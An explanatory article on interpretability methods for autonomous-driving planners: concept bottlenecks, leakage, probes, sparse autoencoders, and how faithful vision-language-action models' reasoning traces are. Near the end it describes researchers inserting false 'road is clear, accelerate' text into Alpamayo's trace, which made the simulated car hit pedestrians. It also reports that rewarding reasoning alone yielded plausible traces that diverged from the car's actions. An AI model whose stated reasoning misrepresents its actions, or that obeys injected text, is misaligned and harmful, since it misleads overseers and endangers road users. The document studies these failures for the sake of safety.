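An engineer who draws a heat map or edits a scene is working on a finished network and has to work out from the outside what its internal values mean. A few research groups instead make the network decide through values that already have names. Such a network contains a concept bottleneck, a layer in which each value stands for something a person can recognize, such as "close to cyclist". The network works in two stages:

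ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first stage, g, turns the input x into a list of concept values ĉ. The second, f, computes the decision ŷ from that list alone. An engineer can read the list and overwrite a value to see whether the decision changes.

The values get their meanings from training examples in which people or software have labelled the concepts. Engineers often train both stages together by minimizing

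L = L_decision + λ L_concept

The first term penalizes bad decisions, and the second penalizes concept values that differ from the labels. If λ is small, training can change what a concept value represents whenever that improves the network's decisions.

### Inside the Concept-Wrapper Network

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) comes from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, first described it in a preprint, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026. They took a planner that Motional had already trained, froze most of it (left its weights unchanged) and replaced the last stage. In simplified notation, the new planner makes a decision as follows:

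1. **Encoder.** The frozen network summarizes the road, the traffic and the car's own motion.
2. **Candidate paths.** A frozen generator proposes 146 paths, τ_1 to τ_146. The network combines each with the summary of the scene to give a list of numbers, z_i.
3. **Concept classifier.** A new part converts these numbers into concept values for that path: ĉ_i = C(z_i).
4. **Reward layer.** Another new part scores the path from its concept values alone: r_i = R(ĉ_i).
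5. **Choice.** The planner takes the path with the highest reward: τ* = τ_k, where k = argmax_i r_i.

The concept classifier learned from 130 million labelled scenes, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The researchers also trained CW-Net to copy the original planner's choices so that adding concepts wouldn't make the car drive worse.

The table applies this to the pedestrian who steps out 20 m ahead, using three paths and invented values. The reward is a weighted sum: −6 × close to pedestrian − 5 × close to cyclist − 1 × hard braking.

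| Path | Close to pedestrian | Close to cyclist | Hard braking | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Swerve left | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −5.3 |
| Brake in lane | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −2.6 |

The car brakes, and an engineer can also tell the passenger why it didn't swerve. Braking scores 2.7 points higher than swerving because the cyclist adds 3.5 points in favour of braking and the penalty for hard braking subtracts 0.8.

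If the planner receives no data about cyclists, "close to cyclist" stays at 0.1 for every path. The reward for swerving then rises to −1.8, and the planner steers towards the cyclist. The concept values still describe the choice faithfully, and an engineer could see from them that the cyclist played no part in it. Motional's planner turned out to lack data about cyclists too.

### Good driving from poor concepts

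On nuPlan, a benchmark that tests planners on recorded city driving, CW-Net's results differed by less than 1% from those of the planners it was compared with. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes the underlying planner as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps". The results are therefore good evidence that the concept layer does little harm to driving performance, but weaker evidence of how well a production planner would drive with one.

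The concept values were often wrong. In the preprint, the classifier's average accuracy was 54%. It caught 77% of the cases in which a concept applied (its recall), but when it reported a concept, it was right only 23% of the time (its precision). For bicycles, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.00.

One reason a planner could choose well from such a list may be that its choice depends on differences between paths. With a weighted sum like the one above, a false alarm that raises a concept's value by the same amount for every path leaves the choice unchanged, though it still misinforms the person watching the display about the road.

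### Three tests in a car

Kenny and colleagues ran all three tests of CW-Net on a closed course or a private lot, in a Motional vehicle with a safety driver. Tomov also mentions data from public roads around Las Vegas, but a person was driving the car during those recordings, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*. CW-Net has therefore not been shown controlling a car in public traffic.

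The test with parked vehicles used a variant in which the concept classifier ran in parallel with the planner's original scoring stage, so the car would have chosen the same path without the concepts. The test can show whether displaying the concepts helps a driver, but it can't support the claim that they determine what the car does.

In another test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The display showed a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped.

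Removing the cone was the strongest part of this test because it ruled out the driver's explanation, regardless of what the display showed. To check whether the phantom vehicle explains the stop, an engineer could set "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero for every path and recalculate the rewards. If the planner then chose to drive on, the concept value would have caused the stop. This check would not show whether the frozen encoder already contained something like a stopped vehicle or the new classifier had misclassified the encoder's output.

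In the third test, the car stopped each time it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the cyclist concept stayed low, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the experimental planner to use this information. The planner chose paths that would have led to a collision, and a backup system stopped the car.

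This is the most useful of the three results because the car's behaviour looked sensible and the display gave the first hint of a dangerous fault. But a classifier with an F1 score of 0.00 for bicycles would probably have given a low value for a cyclist in any scene, so the driver couldn't have known whether the planner was ignoring this cyclist or the classifier was bad at recognising cyclists. Both problems had the same cause here, but they might not with another concept.

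### What people learned from the explanations

Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study that measured how strongly 120 people agreed with a wrong belief about why the car had behaved as it did. Average agreement was 3.37 among those who saw CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 among those who saw a generic explanation. This gap of 1.58 standard deviations is very large for a study of this kind. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the generic group would hold the wrong belief more strongly than one from the CW-Net group about 87% of the time.

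The Rundown describes two online studies for the *Nature* version, one with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another that analysed data from 99 people. The larger study compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. People who saw the concepts predicted the car's actions better, including in surprising events.

In the 120-person and 99-person studies, the comparison group received much less specific information about the planner. The results show that specific, relevant information improves people's predictions, but not whether it matters that the concepts cause the car's choice, because no group saw equally specific explanations that were produced separately from the decision.

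Drivers also needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, according to The Rundown, which cites the project's website. This delay is acceptable on a test track, where the same stop can happen five times in a row, but not in an emergency.

### How far the concepts explain the choice

Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful in how it makes decisions". In the main version of the design, this is true of the last step, where the reward depends only on the concept values. Two paths with identical concept values must therefore get identical rewards. Few other explanations of driving networks come with such a guarantee.

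Tomov goes further and writes, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". The cyclist test is a counterexample, because the backup system braked in that test. The path generator can also be at fault, which is why Kenny and colleagues dropped a fourth case, of phantom braking. The concept values can show why the planner chose one path over the other 145, but if the generator proposed no path around an obstacle, they can't show why.

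The concept values also need explaining. If "close to pedestrian" rises too late, investigators know which value delayed the braking, which is much more than they would know with an ordinary end-to-end car. But to find out why it rose late, they have to look inside the frozen encoder, which is still a deep network, and fall back on heat maps and counterfactual scenes.

The hardest problem is that a value may carry more than its label suggests. Researchers call this information leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as

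I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

Here Y is the correct decision, C_i is the true value of the concept, Ĉ_i is the value the network computes, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The concept leaks if the network's value provides more information about the decision than the true value does.

Suppose there is no pedestrian on the road. For the path where the car drives on, "close to pedestrian" is 0.3, but the network has learned to raise it to 0.4 when the brake lights of the car in front come on. Any sensible display would show both values as "no pedestrian". With the weights above, the reward for driving on falls from −2.3 to −2.9, while the reward for braking stays at −2.6. The car now brakes because of the brake lights, but the record shows only that a slightly higher pedestrian value caused it. That value did cause the braking,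 but a reader could wrongly conclude that the car was responding to a pedestrian.

Leakage can also make it misleading to test a concept by overwriting its value. If the value for "close to pedestrian" also carries a hidden signal about the brake lamps, setting it to zero removes both, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the car had braked for a person. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats leakage as damaging to both interpretation and intervention.

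CW-Net meets some of the conditions under which leakage occurs. It outputs probabilities instead of yes-or-no values, and its designers trained it to copy another planner's choices. Its path-choice accuracy was 94% to 95%, even though most of the concepts it reported were false alarms. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) notes that leakage can let a model perform its task well even when its concept predictions are poor. These figures don't prove that leakage occurred, since false alarms shared by all the paths could produce the same pattern, but they are a good reason to measure leakage before relying on the concepts in an investigation.

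Leakage doesn't make a network perform worse, so ordinary driving tests won't reveal it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a direct check. Researchers take the concepts least related to the correct answer and train two simple classifiers to predict that answer, one from the concepts' true labels and one from the network's values for those concepts. If the second classifier does much better, the values contain information that the labels don't. For a car, engineers might test whether the network's value for "parked car on the opposite side" predicts braking better than the actual presence of a parked car there does.

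Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their leakage measure depended on the classifier used to compute it, and they validated it mainly on synthetic data. A low leakage score also doesn't show that a model decides through its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for leakage about the task and a probabilistic one 0.108. A third design scored only 0.002, because it predicts the answer from the image and its concepts play no part in the decision.

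Engineers can block leakage by rounding each concept to 0 or 1 and training the concepts separately from the decision. In the brake-lamp example, 0.3 and 0.4 would both become 0, which would remove the hidden signal. But rounding could make a planner much worse. "Close to pedestrian" would have the same value for a path 1 m from the pedestrian and one 2 m away, and many of the 146 paths would probably end up with the same reward. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* describes how designers make up for such losses by adding a bypass that carries other information to the decision. The bypass restores performance, but the decision no longer depends only on the named concepts.

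### Probes

The other approach is to look for concepts in a network that was not trained to represent them. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something, such as whether a pedestrian is ahead, from the activations in one layer. Training the probe doesn't change the driving network, so the probe can't affect how the car drives.

A probe could help investigators find out whether an end-to-end car that braked late had detected the pedestrian. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) applied probes to two kinds of driving policy, one trained by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. In the imitation policy, information about surrounding vehicles gradually faded from earlier to later layers. The reinforcement-learning policy represented the vehicles' future behaviour better. If information about a pedestrian faded in the same way, investigators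 might find it in an early layer and see that it had weakened by the layer that produced the path.

However, a probe shows only that information is present in the network. The planned path may depend on something else, as it may in end-to-end networks that also produce object lists.

*Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) shows that a vision-language-action model can encode an instruction many layers before it can plan a path to carry it out. A probe could read the navigation command from the first hidden state with 95% to 98% accuracy, in the kinds of scene where the command varied enough to test. The researchers also passed each layer's activations to the model's own frozen planner. The path it produced from the first state was off by 6.23 m on average, and the path from the last of the 32 later states by 2.11 m. Half of this improvement had arrived by state 15 in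 four of the five kinds of scene.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what engineers think of looking for. A sparse autoencoder finds recurring patterns in the activations without any labels, and people name the patterns afterwards. Networks often store more features than they have neurons, so a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder tries to separate them by writing the activations x as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary D:

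x ≈ Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero

The encoder E learns to map the input x to z = E(x) so that the decoder D can reconstruct x from z with a small error ‖x − D E(x)‖². Ideally, one entry of z is active when there is a car ahead, and another is active when the self-driving car approaches a junction.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trained autoencoders on a small planner with one front camera. The features fell into four groups corresponding to left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. The researchers could recover the planned route direction (left, right or straight) from the most active group with 98.3% accuracy.

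This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the planner receives the route direction as an input and the autoencoder simply recovered it. The accuracy figures for each direction also imply that the car was driving straight ahead in between 78% and 89% of the scenes. A more informative test varied the inputs separately. It showed that about 67% of the variation in the features came from the route direction and the car's past motion, without any contribution from the camera image. The remaining third is more relevant to how the planner reacts to a pedestrian.

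To study that part, Gagvani and colleagues edited images to turn green lights red or to add stop signs and pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. They also increased each feature by hand and measured whether the planner braked more. If a feature represents a reason to stop, the two results should agree. They matched in direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance, and their correlation was 0.172, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. A feature that activates when a pedestrian appears may therefore have little effect on braking.

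Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, examined how features affect a planner's decisions. One of their two planners, GTRS, scores each candidate path separately for collisions, progress, traffic lights and other aspects of driving. The features that responded to a car ahead influenced all of these scores, including the one for traffic lights. Cars often queue at traffic lights, so the planner had apparently learned to treat a close car as evidence about the signal. An engineer could follow up by testing the car at a red light with no car ahead.

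They also found that the most active features were often not the most influential. In one scene, a feature for the yellow markings at left turns was highly active, but it counted against the chosen path, which went straight on. A list of active features would describe the scene, but people could easily mistake it for a list of reasons for the decision. Many features also had no clear meaning.

### Changing features to test them

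Because concepts found in this way are guesses, researchers test them by changing the features and watching what the planner does. *Words in Motion* (2024) builds a control vector for this purpose in a network that predicts how road users will move. The researchers collect examples with opposite properties, such as fast and slow movement, and compute the typical difference v between their activations. They then add a multiple of it to a new example:

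h′ = h + τv

Here h is the original activation and τ sets the strength of the change. The method also uses sparse autoencoders to make the vectors more distinct. If the predicted speed rises steadily as τ increases, the vector causally affects the prediction, though the network may also represent speed in other ways.

Motzkus and Bernhard instead switched off three features that seemed to worsen several of GTRS's scores. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972, but the score for progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538. The changed planner mostly drove more cautiously, so the experiment shows that the features influenced driving, but not what they stood for.

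In the same experiment, inserting the autoencoder lowered the score from 0.524 to 0.496 before anyone switched off a feature, because the reconstruction loses some information. Anyone who uses the autoencoder to explain a crash would therefore need to check that the planner still produces the recorded path with the autoencoder in place.

Larger networks are proving harder to interpret. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied three driving world models, which are networks that predict both how a scene will develop and what the car should do. They grouped related features into blocks and tested whether single blocks could locate roads, cars, large vehicles and traffic lights in the image. Their method's average F1 score was about 0.35. Roads scored about 0.67, so the other three averaged roughly 0.24. Methods that reconstructed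 the activations more accurately did not always find more meaningful features, so low reconstruction error is a poor guide to the quality of an explanation.

Tao and colleagues also prevented two simulated collisions by changing single blocks, one associated with cars and one with roads. They chose both scenes and searched for changes that worked, and each test covered a single four-second plan. The changes were 10.3 times the size of the original activations in the first scene and 2.5 times in the second. Changes that large could slow the car for many reasons, so the avoided collisions are weak evidence that the network normally uses those blocks to decide when to brake.

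## Driving models that state their reasons in words

Some driving models write reasons for their plans, such as "slow down for the pedestrian stepping into the road". Anyone can read such a reason, whereas an engineer who finds an unlabelled feature in a network has to guess what it stands for and then test the guess. But the written reason explains the car's behaviour only if it reflects what produced the planned path. That depends partly on the examples the model learned to write from and partly on how the text is connected to the path.

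### Captions for someone else's driving

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced BDD-X, an early collection of written reasons for what a car does. Workers on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks watched dashcam videos and typed what the car did in one box and why in another. For example, a worker might write that the car is moving into the left lane and give as the reason that a school bus in front is stopping. The videos last about 40 seconds and show cars driven by people, according to *X-Blocks* (2026).

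The workers who wrote the reasons hadn't been in the cars and couldn't ask the drivers, so the reasons are guesses made in hindsight. A network trained on them learns what an onlooker would say about a scene. In the 2018 design, one network controlled the car and a separate one wrote the captions, so the text did not influence or delay the driving.

Wayve's Lingo-1 learned from expert drivers who commented as they drove, according to AutoTechInsight's *Wayve unveils AI model Lingo-1 open-loop driving commentator*. Hindsight affects live commentary less than explanations given afterwards, but drivers can still be wrong about why they braked.

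Lingo-1 only commented on the driving, but its successor LINGO-2 also drives. According to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*, a language model receives the camera images as tokens, along with the car's speed and route, and produces both a path and a commentary. Because one network produces both, they probably match better than a path and a separate network's caption would, but this doesn't show that the path depends on the words. If a model computes the path before it produces the comment, the comment doesn't delay the car's reaction, but it can't have influenced that path either.

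Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), at Wayve and the University of Tübingen, warn in *SimLingo* that a model trained to answer questions about driving scenes may give answers that contradict what the car does. They argue that such training is useful only if the answers are aligned with the car's actions.

### How Alpamayo learned what to write

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a reasoning trace before they plan the path. To train them, NVIDIA needed recordings of human driving paired with suitable explanations. The paper *Alpamayo-R1* criticises earlier datasets for vague advice, for irrelevant details such as sunny weather, and for citing causes the driver couldn't have known about because they appear only later in the video.

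NVIDIA's own dataset has 700,000 video segments. Its human annotators work in three steps:

1. They watch the two seconds before a decision and mark what might have influenced it, such as a pedestrian or a traffic light.
2. They watch the next six seconds and choose what the driver did from a fixed list that includes yielding and changing lanes.
3. They write a sentence that links the decision to the causes they marked.

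NVIDIA considers it essential for people to verify about a tenth of the data. Large models such as GPT-5 label the rest in a similar way.

This procedure keeps future events out of the stated causes, but the annotators still know what the driver did. Suppose a recording shows a pedestrian stepping out and a brake light coming on ahead, and then the car slows. An annotator would probably write that the driver yielded to the pedestrian. If the driver had reacted to the brake light, the label would be wrong, and nobody could tell from the video. Even a correct label gives the human driver's reason, and a network can learn to write the same sentence while using different information to plan its path.

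NVIDIA reports that its structured sentences scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. GPT-5 scored the sentences and agreed with human evaluators in 92% of cases. The score measures plausibility, meaning whether the stated cause would be a sensible reason for the driver's action.

*nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset built by Motional and the University of California, Los Angeles, has a wider range of annotations. It contains 20,000 clips of 20 seconds, about 111 hours, that focus on rare situations. People verified the annotations, which cover spatial relations, decisions and counterfactuals. Such annotations can help train and grade a model's reasoning about traffic. An annotator can judge what would have happened on the road if the car hadn't braked, but researchers have to test a particular network to find out whether it would have braked if no pedestrian had been there.

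### How the text is connected to the path

The path decoder in Alpamayo doesn't have to rely on the trace. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that each layer of the decoder can draw on the values that the language model stored for the images, the instructions, the car's recent motion and the trace. During training, the decoder learns how much weight to give each of them, so it could learn to plan almost entirely from the images.

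Other research models connect their reasoning to the planned path differently. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with tokens that represent the path, so the path can depend on every word before it. ORION condenses its reasoning into a single internal "planning token" and gives the planner that token instead of the finished text. OneVL computes the path from internal values that an auxiliary decoder also turns into words, so changing the words can't change the path.

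Alpamayo has to finish writing its reasons before it plans, and this writing takes up most of the 99 milliseconds that NVIDIA measured per decision. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that writing took 78.5% of the computing time in a version with about 10 billion parameters. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) also identifies reasoning as the main bottleneck, followed by path generation.

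The total can be far longer on other hardware and software. NVIDIA's Abhinaw Priyadershi and Jelena Frtunikj needed 8 to 15 seconds per decision when they ran the large model on a data-centre graphics chip. A car at 50 km/h would travel 110 to 210 m in that time. Their research set-up wasn't meant to drive a car, but it shows that a time of 99 milliseconds can't be assumed.

*Alpamayo-R1* suggests that future models could write traces only in ambiguous or safety-critical scenes. That would save computing time on quiet roads, but the model would still take time to write traces in the scenes where the car has the least time to spare.

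### Rewarding text and path for matching

NVIDIA argues that training can both make the trace more reliable and improve the driving. After a first round of imitation, it used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for the trace itself and for its match with the path. Another AI model graded the trace from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference label. Software then checked the match by converting the path into simple actions, such as slowing gently or steering left, and comparing them with the behaviour described in the trace. The model received 1 if both speed and steering matched and 0 otherwise.

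| Training | Average path error | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Consistency of text and path (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| + reward for reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| + rewards for reasoning and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| + rewards for reasoning, consistency and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 |

The second row shows that judging reasoning traces by how good they sound can be misleading. Rewarding only the reasoning raised its grade by almost half, but made the text a worse guide to what the car would do.

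Adding the consistency reward reversed this, and the path error fell to 1.92 m, 9.4% lower than after imitation alone. The rise in consistency is unsurprising because NVIDIA trained the model on that measure. The lower path error is stronger evidence because neither reward measured it directly. A plausible explanation is that the grader brings the text closer to the human driver's actual decision, and the consistency reward then brings the path closer to the text. These results come from a small version of the model with half a billion parameters.

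NVIDIA also compared models trained with and without reasoning. On difficult scenes, reasoning reduced the error of the best of six proposed paths from 0.994 to 0.868 m. In 75 simulated scenes, the car left the road in 11% of runs with reasoning and 17% without it. The rate of close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which is well within the margin of error. Reasoning seems to help, but the benefit may come mostly from what the network learned during training, and little from the sentence it writes while driving.

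### What agreement can and can't show

A model's reasoning trace may match the path it plans without having affected that path, because the model can produce both from the same images. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) notes that the same doubt applies to language models' reasoning in general.

If a model's planned path changes a great deal while its reasoning trace stays the same, the trace has probably left out whatever changed the path. A small change in the path is weaker evidence of an omission, because "yield to the pedestrian" can describe both gentle and hard braking.

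Timing can also create a mismatch between the text and the action. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo in a driving simulator at Uber. Within 10 m of a crossing pedestrian, the text and the action agreed only 40% of the time for Alpamayo-R1 and 47% for Alpamayo 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low figures to the model braking early, so that the car was already crawling while the text still called for it to slow down.

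On unusual roads, even agreement between the stated reasoning and the planned path is fairly rare. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, collected 1,000 scenarios such as roadworks, accidents and bad weather. They compared four steering and acceleration actions described in each reasoning trace with the planned path. All four matched in only 16% of scenarios for Alpamayo 1.5 and 14% for its successor, Alpamayo 2. Requiring all four is strict, but even individually the actions matched only 61% and 56% of the time. NVIDIA's figure of 0.85 comes from its own data, a different matching rule and a much smaller model, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, the consistency NVIDIA measured may not carry over to rare situations.

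### Corrupting the images

Removing the camera images is one way to test whether a model's words depend on them. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with DriveBench, a set of 19,200 images and 20,498 questions about perception, prediction, planning and explanation. They tested vision-language models in 17 settings, which included clean images, corrupted images and no images. The models often gave plausible answers even when the images were badly degraded or missing, by drawing on general knowledge and hints in the questions. An answer that a model can also give without the image is poor evidence that the model based it on the scene. DriveBench tests only the answers, so it can't show whether they influence the car's path.

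In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) compared changes in Alpamayo-R1's reasoning trace with changes in its planned path. They ran the model on 1,996 recorded clips, first with clean images and then with eight disturbances: four levels of noise, two levels of fog, one of darkness and one of glare. The trace changed by at least one word in 34% of the 15,968 comparisons. In those cases, the path moved by 21.8 m on average, compared with 4.1 m when the trace stayed the same.

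These distances are larger than the typical shift at each point, because the measure takes the square root of the sum of the squared distances at all 64 points of the path. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives a typical shift of about 2.7 m per point when the trace changed and 0.5 m when it didn't. The ratio is still about five to one.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest using a changed trace as an alarm. They counted a path change as unsafe if it exceeded 5 m on their measure, or roughly 0.6 m per point. The trace changed in 65% of these unsafe cases and stayed the same word for word in the other 35%. Some of those 35% may have been path changes small enough for the same sentence to cover both paths, but in others the trace probably left out something that mattered.

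Conversely, darkness changed 39% of the traces but increased the average path error by only 5 cm. The model wrote that the lane ahead was clear just as confidently with degraded images as with clean ones, so its wording did not reveal poor visibility. A car on the road has no clean copy of a foggy image for comparison, so it would have to look for sudden changes between successive traces. Priyadershi and Frtunikj have not yet tested this method.

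The link between the reasoning trace and the path is a correlation. Fog could disrupt the values the network uses to produce both, even if the text has no effect on the path.

A more targeted test erases only the object named in the trace. Manalu and colleagues did this for 425 objects across Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo 1.5 and AutoVLA, and none of the models' new traces treated the erased object as still present. This shows that the stated reasons respond to the scene, but the new path didn't always match the manoeuvre in the new trace.

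### Deleting and rewriting the trace

Manalu and colleagues also changed the words while leaving the images alone. They deleted traces, rewrote or negated the stated decision, or replaced it with a decision from another scene. For example, they turned "nudge left" into "nudge right". Any change of wording might disturb a network a little, so they also made a harmless paraphrase of each trace and subtracted its effect:

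Δ = D(a_edit, a) − D(a_paraphrase, a)

Here a is the path planned from the original trace, a_edit and a_paraphrase are the paths planned from the altered traces, and D is the average distance between two paths. The table gives the mean Δ in metres for 349 recorded driving events. The last column gives the change in the path with the cameras blanked instead.

| Model | Trace deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
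|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.475 | 3.28 |

Removing AutoVLA's text affected its output much more than negating the decision stated in the text. On a second dataset, its path went to the side named in the text in 187 of 202 scenes, but negating the decision moved the path only 0.016 m more than a paraphrase did. Most of that agreement therefore probably comes from a common cause of both the text and the path.

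Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text, but even the most effective edit moved the path only a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did. The model was more sensitive to meaning than Alpamayo-R1, whose released version was trained by imitation only. This fits NVIDIA's claim that reinforcement learning strengthens the link between the text and the path. Manalu and colleagues describe this training difference as the only one between the two models, but Nguyen and colleagues report that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

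Studies differ on whether removing the trace makes driving worse. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that Alpamayo-R1's average path error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 m without the trace, with increases in all nine image conditions. When Wagner and colleagues hid the trace from the path decoder in the two later models, the error fell slightly, from 3.30 to 2.95 m in Alpamayo 1.5 and from 2.51 to 2.44 m in Alpamayo 2.

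The difference in methods may matter. Priyadershi and Frtunikj cut the model off after a single token, which may have put it in a state it rarely met in training. Wagner and colleagues let the model write its trace as usual and then hid the trace. The figures for deleted traces in the table suggest that the older model may also have relied more on having some text there.

Wagner and colleagues also made the models' written traces more and more random until they were nonsense, but the two later Alpamayo models still planned largely sensible paths. For an investigator with only a sensible path and a sensible trace from such a model, the trace would be weak evidence of how the model planned the path.

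### A false sentence about a real pedestrian

Nguyen and colleagues let the edited models drive in the simulator. They first removed each model's own text and put it back unchanged. This did not change the path, so any later difference had to come from the new text.

ORION's text can evidently affect the car, but through learned patterns that have little to do with what the words mean. Nguyen and colleagues took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it on an empty road. It shortened the distance the car planned to cover in three seconds by 0.44 m on average. The same words shuffled into gibberish shortened it by 0.43 m, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 m. Before this test, ORION had looked like the most faithful model because its text and actions agreed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene.

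Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the inserted sentences. On an empty road, a sentence about a pedestrian shortened the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 m, and one about a car shortened it by 0.39 m. An instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 m. These effects added up, and when the researchers inserted the sentence about a car at every step, the simulated vehicle travelled 20 m less in six seconds.

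They then placed an obstacle in the simulated road and inserted false text stating that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Without the false text, Alpamayo always stopped.

These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real images, and the simulator's unfamiliar graphics may have made the decoder rely more on the text. That would also help explain why Wagner and colleagues found that the same model depended so weakly on its text. Another reason may be that nonsense, unlike a clear false instruction, doesn't push the car in any particular direction. Together, the tests suggest that Alpamayo 1.5 plans mainly from the images, and that the text matters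 most when it is specific and the images give only weak evidence.

A pedestrian stepping out from behind a van could be such a case, because the cameras at first record only a small part of her and a mistaken trace might change the decision. Even without tampering, between 2% and 19% of Alpamayo 1.5's traces in the simulated pedestrian scenes mentioned something that wasn't there. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. If the path depends on the text, the text helps explain the path, but an error in the text can also cause a crash.

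### Driving by the stated actions

Engineers could make the car follow the model's stated actions by calculating its path from them. Wagner and colleagues extracted the steering and acceleration actions from each reasoning trace and used a simple model of the car's motion to calculate a path. This improved the driving scores of eight of the ten models they tested, which suggests that the actions those models stated were often better than the ones in their planned paths.

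The two exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, the best planners in the comparison. For Alpamayo 2, the driving score fell from 5.06 to 4.69 out of 10, and the path error rose from 2.51 to 3.27 m. Its own decoder drives better when it can depart from the text, perhaps because a short sentence leaves out details that the images contain. For example, "Brake for the pedestrian" doesn't specify how hard to brake or exactly when to start.

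If a manufacturer accepted this loss, the car's written decision would determine its path. After a late stop, investigators could read which instruction the car had followed and when that instruction had changed. They would still have to find out why the network wrote "keep speed" for two more cycles after the pedestrian appeared, and the reason it gave after "because" might not explain this.

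## Limits that no explanation method removes

Better tools should reduce some of the problems described so far. Others would remain even with perfect records and unlimited computing power, because they come from the complexity of driving, the way each action changes what happens next, or the examples a network learned from. Most of the limits below are partly fundamental and partly due to current engineering.

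### Short accounts of a complex policy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong". If a short account of a driving network matched it in every situation, engineers could discard the network and use the account to drive the car. If no short policy drives as well as the network, every short account of it must be wrong in some situations. An account that matches the network 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a reader may be unable to tell which cases those are.

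Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, puts this into mathematics. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. For a network f, the smallest error E that any explanation g of at most k bits can achieve is

ε_f(k) = inf E(f, g), over all g with K(g) ≤ k

If k is less than K(f), this error must be above zero, because an error-free explanation would be a program for f shorter than the shortest one. This doesn't show how large the error is or where it occurs, and it might affect only images that no camera would ever record.

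Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the AI's performance to the argument. They prove that, apart from small terms,

log-perplexity + length of the explanation ≥ E[C(Y | X)]

Perplexity measures how badly the AI predicts the right output Y. C(Y | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces Y from the input X, and E is the average over situations. The explanation must let a reader work out the AI's behaviour on every input. If the right-hand side is large, either the AI performs poorly or the explanation is too long to read. Suzuki and Wang therefore advise explaining only the parts that matter for the application.

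The result probably matters more for chatbots than for a single driving decision. A planned path takes less than a kilobyte to store, and a program can contain the path itself, so the right-hand side of the inequality can't be much more than a kilobyte, which is less than a page of text holds. The inequality is hard to satisfy only if the output is much longer, such as all the paths from a whole journey.

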